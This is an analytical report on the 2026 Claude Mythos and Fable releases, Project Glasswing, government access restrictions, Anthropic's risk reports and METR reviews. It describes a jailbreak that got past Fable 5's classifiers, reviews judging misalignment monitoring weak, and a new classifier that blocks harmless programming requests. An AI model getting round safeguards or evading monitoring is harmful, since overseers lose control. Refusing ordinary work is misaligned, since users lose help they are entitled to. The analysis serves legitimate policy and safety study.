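Nobody has published a count of attacks prevented, and one would be hard to produce because an attack that never happens leaves no record. Anthropic gives one concrete case, in which the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The fraud relied on a hacked email account and fake phone calls, so the case is evidence that the model is useful in security work, but not that repairing software flaws stopped an attack.

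The nearest substitute is the share of flaws that attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help, and attackers were known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was about the same. If attackers would have used 1.3% of the 629 patched open-source flaws, the patches stopped them from using about eight.

Eight is a very rough estimate and could easily be too low. Evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public, and attackers with better AI might use a larger share of the flaws. A single flaw in widely used software can also expose thousands of organisations, so preventing eight could be worth far more than the project cost. But a patch protects only the people who install it. The calculation mainly shows why we should not count 10,000 flaws found as 10,000 attacks prevented.

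Publishing so many flaws could also give attackers more to work with, but Garrity's figures do not clearly show that this had happened by the middle of 2026. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number published had risen sharply. Attackers had used only one of the 126 published flaws that he traced to Glasswing.

### Did defenders need this model?

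If older models could have found the same flaws, much of the benefit did not depend on Mythos Preview. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined this question in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different answer for each.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

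The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Glasswing had brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. One security company reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that several AI scanners had already examined.

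Epoch AI concluded that the model helped defenders mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms matter a great deal when human checking is the bottleneck. Garrity's comparison casts some doubt on the claim about judging seriousness, although a model can overrate flaws and still rank them better than its predecessors did.

This result weakens the case that Mythos Preview was needed for defence. Its clearest advance was in writing exploits, the skill that attackers need most, while weaker models could already do much of the work of finding flaws. Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves a person from having to check. Still, the counterfactual benefit is well below the total number of flaws found.

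The repair figures support the same conclusion. In the three weeks before the May update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times as many as the open-source maintainers were known to have patched by November. Anthropic explains that companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can work through reports from outside. This suggests that who received the help mattered more than how capable the model was.

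A fair test would have cost far less than the $100 million. Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview and its best public model the same budget and the same code, then counted the confirmed flaws each found. Mozilla's tenfold increase comes closest to this comparison, but the two searches covered different versions of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of effort.

### The June releases

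On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. On June 9 it decided that its safeguards were ready and released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 new members.

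Fable 5 used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

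The design was a sensible way to separate the benefits from the risk. A programmer could use the better model for ordinary work without getting its hacking skills. Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to finish a code change in one day that would have taken a team more than two months.

But the safeguards also blocked some of the benefits that Anthropic cited to promote the release. Anthropic said its staff had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold and to produce strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, so the public could not yet use it for drug design. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access later. These results don't help to justify releasing Fable 5, because only the restricted version could provide them.

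### The withdrawal and return

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had turned the models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The reasons emerged gradually. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and the White House worried that China could gain access to Mythos 5, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

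Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the finding was. The technique got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is an argument about marginal risk, and it is a good one if the tests were sound. However, the government could reasonably have worried about what else the technique might unlock, especially as British testers had made progress towards a broader technique. That worry would have justified a short pause for testing, but it does not explain why the order was based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

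Anthropic also warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and it had promised government testers earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, interpreted the reversal as a sign that such controls are hard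 to sustain while other companies offer models with similar abilities.

### The benefits nobody estimated

Neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have published an estimate of the benefits lost during those 19 days. Anthropic said the order had recalled a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but the number of people affected doesn't show how much they lost.

The loss was probably modest for most users. They could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models, and they could do some of the delayed work in July. Defenders lost even less, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Glasswing partners could apparently go back to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better. Thousands of known flaws also still needed human attention, so a slightly weaker tool for finding more would have delayed few repairs.

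Some drawbacks are harder to see. Companies that had built products on Fable 5 learned that they could lose access to it overnight, which may have made them slower to depend on it. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and this continued after the model returned. Anthropic acknowledged the problem but gave no figure.

An estimate was feasible. Anthropic knew how much its customers used Fable 5 in its first three days and what they switched to afterwards. The government could have asked for those figures and compared them with the harm it expected to prevent. It did not publish an estimate of that harm either.

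OpenAI soon took the same approach. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

AI had not transformed cyberattacks by mid-2026. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of that year, attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods.

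Attacks then rose sharply. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

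The rise began about two months after Fable 5 returned, but many other models came out in the same period, so the timing alone does not show that the June releases caused it. The British agency said that attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The resold access could include Claude models, so these reports do not rule out a role for Anthropic's models. They do show that attackers had other options that withholding Fable 5 would not have removed.

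The rise does not show that Glasswing failed, either, because there might have been more attacks without the repairs, and nobody knows how many. The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that organisations had not taken known precautions, and searching for unknown flaws does little to fix that.

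The attacks provide some evidence of how long a head start lasts. Attackers were causing serious trouble with ordinary tools within six months of Glasswing's launch, when maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the reported flaws. To learn more about particular releases, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used, which flaw the attack exploited and whether a patch was already available.

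### What staged access can achieve

Staged access means giving a model first to a few users and then to more as evidence about it accumulates. It resembles the slow early adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend for technologies that may turn out to be dangerous. Society gets some of the benefit early, and a mistake affects fewer people.

Glasswing shows that a restricted release can work. Partners such as Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws while the public had no access, and Anthropic used the two months before June to build safeguards. The restricted stage also showed that repairing flaws was the bottleneck, which few people could have confirmed without trying.

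Staged access helps only if somebody acts on what the early stage reveals. In May Anthropic made the general release depend on stronger safeguards but set no target for patching the reported flaws, so the release went ahead with most of them still open. This was defensible, because the classifiers were meant to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills. But the safeguards on Fable 5 could not slow rival developers. A model on Epoch AI's trend line would match Mythos Preview about seven months after April, around early November, when 88% of the reported open-source flaws were not known to be patched. Defenders may have longer against criminals who rely on open models, which trail the best ones by some months.

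Anthropic could also have spent more of its money on fixing flaws. It set aside up to 25 times as much for using the model as it donated to open-source groups, although maintainers soon had more reports than they could handle. Paying people to check and write patches would probably have prevented more harm than finding another 10,000 flaws.

Restricting access does not make a dangerous model safe, because every new member adds people who could misuse it or lose control of their accounts. The benefit of an early stage also comes partly from the developer's willingness to stop if the results are bad, and stopping is hard for a company with paying customers waiting.

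### The objection that it favours chosen organisations

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". Some of them sell security products, and others compete with smaller AI developers. Early use of the most capable model could strengthen their position, since Mythos Preview was good at general programming as well as security. Small companies and hospitals not on the list faced the same attackers without the model's help.

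The reply is that repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in every country benefit, and the same is true of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. If only 50 organisations can have the model, it makes sense to choose those whose code the most people depend on. This reply is weaker for a bank that uses the model to protect its own systems, because the benefit goes mainly to the bank and its customers. Anthropic could have partly answered the objection by publishing how many people each partner's repairs protected.

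Access became more unfair in June, when the government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations while foreign partners were still waiting. As of October, the administration had not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders could not see the rules for later releases or tell whether developers could share the models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

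Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which is fairer than access by invitation. Anthropic still runs the programme and decides who qualifies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like this one. Such a body could choose members by how many people their software protects and how quickly they can fix it, and it would have no reason to favour Anthropic's customers.

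## How AI companies judge that benefits justify their risks

When Anthropic decided that Fable 5 was ready for the public, it followed rules that it had written and could change. These rules are its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, first published in September 2023. Until early 2026, Anthropic promised in the policy to keep the risk from its models acceptably low. It now promises instead to explain every few months whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

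### From acceptable risk to justified risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, restated a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Each dangerous ability had a threshold at which Anthropic had to have matching safeguards. For example, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If Anthropic didn't have the safeguards, it had to find a stopgap that protected people equally well. If it couldn't, it would replace the model with a weaker one and pause training of comparable models until its security was good enough.

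Anthropic said it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it set these standards, but the standards allowed no exemption for especially useful models.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangered the world, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models "would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that the original 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Many people still thought that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause, and Anthropic did not correct them.

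Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also dropped it because the old thresholds gave the company an incentive to deny that a model had crossed one, since crossing could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

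Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps much of the old standard, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including protections against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as its current ones. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

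The old rule made a model that was too dangerous unacceptable however many diseases it might cure, whereas under the new one a large enough benefit could in principle justify any risk. The policy does not specify how large or how likely a benefit must be, or what evidence would establish it. It also does not require Anthropic to look for a safer alternative, which NSABB had made a condition for funding the most dangerous pathogen research.

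### Extra duties when the whole industry is dangerous

Anthropic's risk reports cover both marginal risk and absolute risk, which is the danger the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company could find the absolute risk alarming and still argue that its own contribution is small.

The policy allows this argument but attaches conditions. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also report:

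- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body outside the company's management meant to protect its public mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

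These conditions add scrutiny where a company is most likely to fool itself. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk counts as high. In February and August 2026, it gave each of the main risks it assessed a rating of low or very low, so the extra duties have apparently never applied. Williams and Freund thought the old exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new conditions similarly tempt it to call the absolute risk low, because it then avoids a fuller benefits analysis and two approvals.

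### The February 2026 determination

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about four of its more than 100 pages to benefits. Anthropic counts only its "differential impacts", meaning what it contributes beyond the industry as a whole. This is the right comparison because it excludes benefits that would have occurred without Anthropic.

| Claimed benefit | Evidence offered | Figures | Where the benefit comes from |
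|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI for good causes | Discounts for nonprofits and a support team for users who benefit society | 70–75% off, but nothing on what users achieved | The models |
| Faster science | Tools that connect Claude to genomics software and scientific papers | Over 10,000 scientists used the connectors in 28 days, but no count of discoveries | The models |
| Safety methods that others can copy | Published methods for training, testing and understanding models | None | Mostly Anthropic's place at the frontier |
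| Protection against misuse and theft | Published defences against jailbreaks and theft of models | None | Mostly Anthropic's place at the frontier |
| A safety policy that others can copy | Anthropic was the first to adopt such a policy | None | Anthropic's place at the frontier |
| Warnings about AI's dangers | Studies of bad behaviour in its own models, and reports on each release | None | Both |
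| Advice and data for governments | Analysis of one California safety bill, support for another, and data on jobs and elections | None | Mostly Anthropic's place at the frontier |

The two rows with figures give the size of a discount and the number of people who used some tools, which are only surrogate measures of benefit. Ten thousand scientists might have used the connectors to make important discoveries, or just to find papers slightly faster.

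Several of the benefits also don't require a frontier model. Any software company can give nonprofits a discount, and researchers elsewhere can study how smaller models work. Anthropic's argument is stronger for safeguards that must work in a competitive product. The company says a frontier developer is best placed to reduce their cost, because outsiders would be "theorizing about how to make these practices work". A rival is more likely to copy a safeguard that a successful company already uses with millions of customers.

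In its two-sentence formal conclusion, Anthropic says it believes that its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities". The benefit is therefore mostly an opportunity to do good later. Anthropic explains that the section is brief because it considers the risks low, and that its argument may have to rely more on benefits if the risks rise.

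The cures that Amodei promises in his essays play almost no part in this conclusion. This is consistent with counting only the benefits that Anthropic itself adds. But it means that the company makes little use of its most persuasive public argument for building AI when it formally compares benefits with risks.

"Low" is also too vague for such a comparison. Many people would call a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction low, but it would mean about 800,000 expected deaths. Discounts and economic data could not make up for a loss of that size. Of the benefits in the table, a reduction in the danger from other companies' models is the most likely to be large enough, but Anthropic does not estimate it.

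Anthropic acknowledges that competing at the frontier can speed up AI development elsewhere, which gives society less time to prepare. It calls this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions but says it is hard to analyse. The same competitive position that gives Anthropic its influence also creates this pressure, so any estimate of the benefit should subtract the harm.

### The August 2026 determination

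By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, but it did not change its conclusion about benefits.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on it, also goes through the benefits section, which again concludes that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test. The claimed benefits fall into four groups:

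- **Use of the models:** the restricted release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and work on other beneficial uses.
- **Safer conduct:** robust safeguards, rules on keeping user data, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and research on models' character, alignment and welfare.
- **Public information and policy:** reports on models and risks, support for state safety laws, opposition to a federal override of those laws, proposals for national rules, and work on job losses.
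- **Example to others:** commercial success while behaving responsibly, and acceptance of independent scrutiny.

Mowshowitz gives no figures for any of these. He thinks several have real merit but that they fall "far short" of what he had hoped for from Anthropic. He writes that the company "cannot be objective about" the conclusion, though he sees both sides of the argument.

Anthropic's own safeguards already lower the risk rating, so also listing them as a benefit counts them twice, unless the claimed benefit is that other companies copy them.

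Some of the safeguards also failed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to Mowshowitz, about 50,000 people took part, and the filters stayed off because the system had marked the traffic as internal. They were off for eleven months, so they were probably already off when Anthropic cited them in February. Anthropic thought the direct danger was small but worried it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

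The disclosure is also evidence for another claimed benefit, informing the public, because outsiders would probably not have learned of the failure otherwise. Anthropic also revealed that it had repeatedly trained models on material it had meant to exclude. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because they contained so much new and embarrassing information. This benefit has some of the most direct evidence of any that are claimed, although nobody has shown how much the information reduces risk.

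The August edition also describes Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to keep the model internal but was not slowing development broadly. The public can't use such a model directly, so its benefits would have to come through Anthropic's research or later products. It could still be stolen or misbehave inside the company. Judging the benefits and risks of the company as a whole therefore can't establish whether building Model 2 was worthwhile.

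### Numbers for a risk but not for the benefits

Anthropic did put rough figures on one danger, a new biological weapon much worse than Covid-19. Mowshowitz reports three estimates: a 1–10% chance that a capable group tries to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident. With ten such groups, these multiply to a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range he gives. He thinks even the top figure is too low, partly because laboratories have accidentally released pathogens before.

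Estimates like these could provide a target for the benefits. Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected harm. If the figure is $200 billion, the top estimate of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, means $40 billion of expected harm a year. For an event ten times worse than Covid-19, it would be $400 billion. If Anthropic's models raised the probability of that worse event by a hundredth of its value, they would add $4 billion a year in expected harm. To offset that harm alone, each of the 10,000 scientists using Claude's connectors would have to produce an extra $400,000 of value a year.

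The $200 billion and the hundredth are invented, and other benefits would also help offset the risk. But Anthropic could replace both figures with its own estimates and show how much good its models must do to justify their risks. Its readers, like readers of Gryphon's study of pathogen research, get some numbers for the harm but only descriptions of most of the benefits.

Anthropic has better evidence of benefits than its risk reports suggest. Its first *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude during an Ebola outbreak to produce situation reports in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had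 given birth with a health worker present.

These uses already help people with serious problems. They do not save lives directly, because somebody must still act on the Ebola report or find out why women are not returning to the clinic. Many existing models can also summarise records, so the examples support keeping today's AI more than building a riskier successor. The company's figure of more than 33,000 serious software flaws has the same weakness as the Glasswing totals, since finding a flaw does not repair it.

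### The argument that rivals would go ahead anyway

Anthropic may be right that other companies would build similar models if it left the frontier, but every developer can use that argument.

Suppose five companies are building similar models. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if all five go ahead, 9.5% if four do, and zero if none does. Each company can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point. Those contributions total 2.5 points, so no company takes responsibility for the other 7.5. Each company's decision to go ahead can therefore look reasonable, even if the combined result is one that no one would have chosen.

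Anthropic recognises this problem and says the best solution is for third parties to govern every frontier developer. Williams and Freund replied in early 2026 that the company should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. That June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework asking governments to make developers test for catastrophic risks, work with outside evaluators and disclose incidents. A developer that cites its rivals' behaviour as a reason to continue should support rules that would bind every developer, and Anthropic has at least done that.

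The policy also limits when Anthropic can use its rivals as a reason to proceed. If the company has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. Anthropic would have little reason to make either promise if it only wanted an excuse to proceed.

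Both promises will be hard to enforce. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must also know what its rivals have built and how well they protect it, but it admits it will often lack that information. Hidden capabilities cause the same difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms.

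Another weakness is that the argument treats rivals' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but it helps create some of those risks. In August it acknowledged that competitors copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research and learn from its methods, and that its commercial success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that falling behind Anthropic seems to make OpenAI push harder.

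To make the world safer, Anthropic's influence on other companies must therefore reduce risk by more than Anthropic adds through its own models and by encouraging a race. Suppose the other companies would impose a 5% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic did not exist, and Anthropic's own models add 0.1 percentage points. Its influence must then cut the others' risk by more than a fiftieth. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to add half a point, the required cut rises to more than 0.6 points, about an eighth of the original 5%.

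There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety framework influenced other companies and lawmakers. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and they say these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is much less clear whether the frameworks have reduced the risk. Williams and Freund also fear that rivals will use the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own.

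Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Showing that Anthropic is safer than its competitors can support the claim that it makes things less bad, but doesn't establish that the public should accept the total risk.

### How other companies treat benefits

Other developers have also said that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its own adoption of the measures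 might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Because several frameworks contain exceptions like these, one careless company could give the others a reason to lower their standards.

Meta gave benefits the clearest role. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 said that the company would consider benefits and risks together when deciding how to develop and release advanced AI. But Meta also said it would stop developing a model that would make possible a catastrophe people could not otherwise cause, if it could not reduce the danger. Under their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind based their decisions mainly on whether safeguards were adequate, as Anthropic did at the time.

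| Company and version | How benefits count | How rivals' conduct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must explain whether they justify the risks | Can support a marginal-risk argument, with extra duties if the industry's risk is high |
| Meta, February 2025 | Considered together with the risks, up to a limit | Risk depends on what a model adds to existing dangers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate test; safeguards must be sufficient | May justify relaxing requirements, under conditions |
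| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No separate test; safeguards must be adequate | May affect whether it adopts the measures |

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. When Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, no frontier company other than Anthropic gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic's four pages on benefits are thin, but they give critics specific claims to challenge.

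### What METR reviewed

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined the section of the February edition arguing that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, a possibility that Anthropic had overlooked.

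In a separate review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the organisations that use it. METR used public evidence, its own test results and confidential material from Anthropic.

METR returned to the subject in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the August edition "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based partly on examples withheld from the public, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

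The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR staff much more access and dropped its veto over their reports.

If the reviewers are right that the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, the rating could change quickly as models improve. The benefits would then have to justify much more risk, and a brief section that was tolerable in February would no longer be enough.

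All three METR reviews dealt with risks, and no independent reviewer appears to have examined the benefits as closely. METR noticed one miscounted answer in a staff survey, but nobody has published a comparable check of how many scientists used Claude's tools, what they discovered or whether an older model would have worked as well. Mowshowitz assessed the benefits only briefly, at the end of a commentary mostly about risk.

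The policy makes this imbalance likely. Under it, Anthropic asks external reviewers whether there is enough information to assess the risks, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could use the questions about reasoning and disagreement to challenge a claimed benefit, but the policy doesn't require reviewers to do so.

### Conflicts of interest

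Anthropic's experts draft each risk report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to build or release next. Williams and Freund describe this as the company "grading its own homework". Applicants under the 2026 US policy on pathogen research also make the first estimate of their research's benefits, but a government body then reviews that estimate.

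Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers show that it recognizes the problem of conflicts of interest. A reviewer may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. But Amodei, who approves the reports, co-founded Anthropic and owns part of it. Most readers would discount a pathogen researcher's estimate of the benefits of their own research because the researcher has a stake in it.

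The conflict need not involve dishonesty. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. If executives sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, they can count almost anything that helps the company as a benefit to the public, including more revenue, a larger computing budget and a faster release.

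SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares, presented the offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. In the same filing, it warned investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). A company with such large commitments for computing power would find it very expensive to conclude that the benefits no longer justify the risks.

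The Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a better position to judge. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's share structure, its trustees may not hold company stock directly, and they elect a majority of the board. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of any section of a risk report, so it could ask independent economists and scientists to examine the benefits under the existing policy. The Trust had not requested a review of any part of the August edition when Anthropic published it.

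## What regulators require developers to prove about benefits

Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose AI nor California's AI law requires an outside review of the benefits a developer claims, though Anthropic's trustees may ask for such a review of the company's claims. Drug companies, by contrast, must prove that a product works before they can sell it, and the regulator checks the proof.

### How a drug's seller proves that it works

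Since 1938 US law has required drug companies to show that a new drug is safe. In 1962 Congress also required "substantial evidence" that the drug works, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The law defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA traditionally took this to mean at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirming evidence.

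The FDA then reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market before 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them (31%) ineffective, including many that doctors had prescribed for years.

Demanding proof also has a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Other economists doubted that the law caused the whole decline, since fewer new drugs appeared in Britain too.

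A drug that works must also do enough good to outweigh its risks. FDA reviewers assess this under four headings: the condition, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. Under each heading they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions. Their final judgment is qualitative, so the framework does not remove the difficulty Gryphon had in comparing numbers with descriptions. But a drug's benefits and harms usually affect the same patients and are measured in the same trials, which makes them far easier to compare. Because reviewers look at existing treatments, they also have to consider counterfactual benefit, although a company does not generally have to prove that its drug is better than those already on sale.

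Amodei has compared the AI rules he wants with those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He would make developers test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Of his three examples, regulators require proof of benefit only for drugs. A buyer can tell whether a car runs, but a patient who recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible. AI is in between. Programmers can see whether a model's code works, although METR's first trial found that they could be wrong about whether using AI saved them time. Users can't tell from today's models whether the next one will cure cancer, and developers use such claims to justify catastrophic risk.

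### Makena and approval on a surrogate measure

The FDA can approve a drug sooner if it treats a serious condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Under this route, called accelerated approval, the company may rely on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". It must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do better. The FDA created the route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, when blood tests could show within months whether a drug was likely to help, and patients would have died waiting for survival data.

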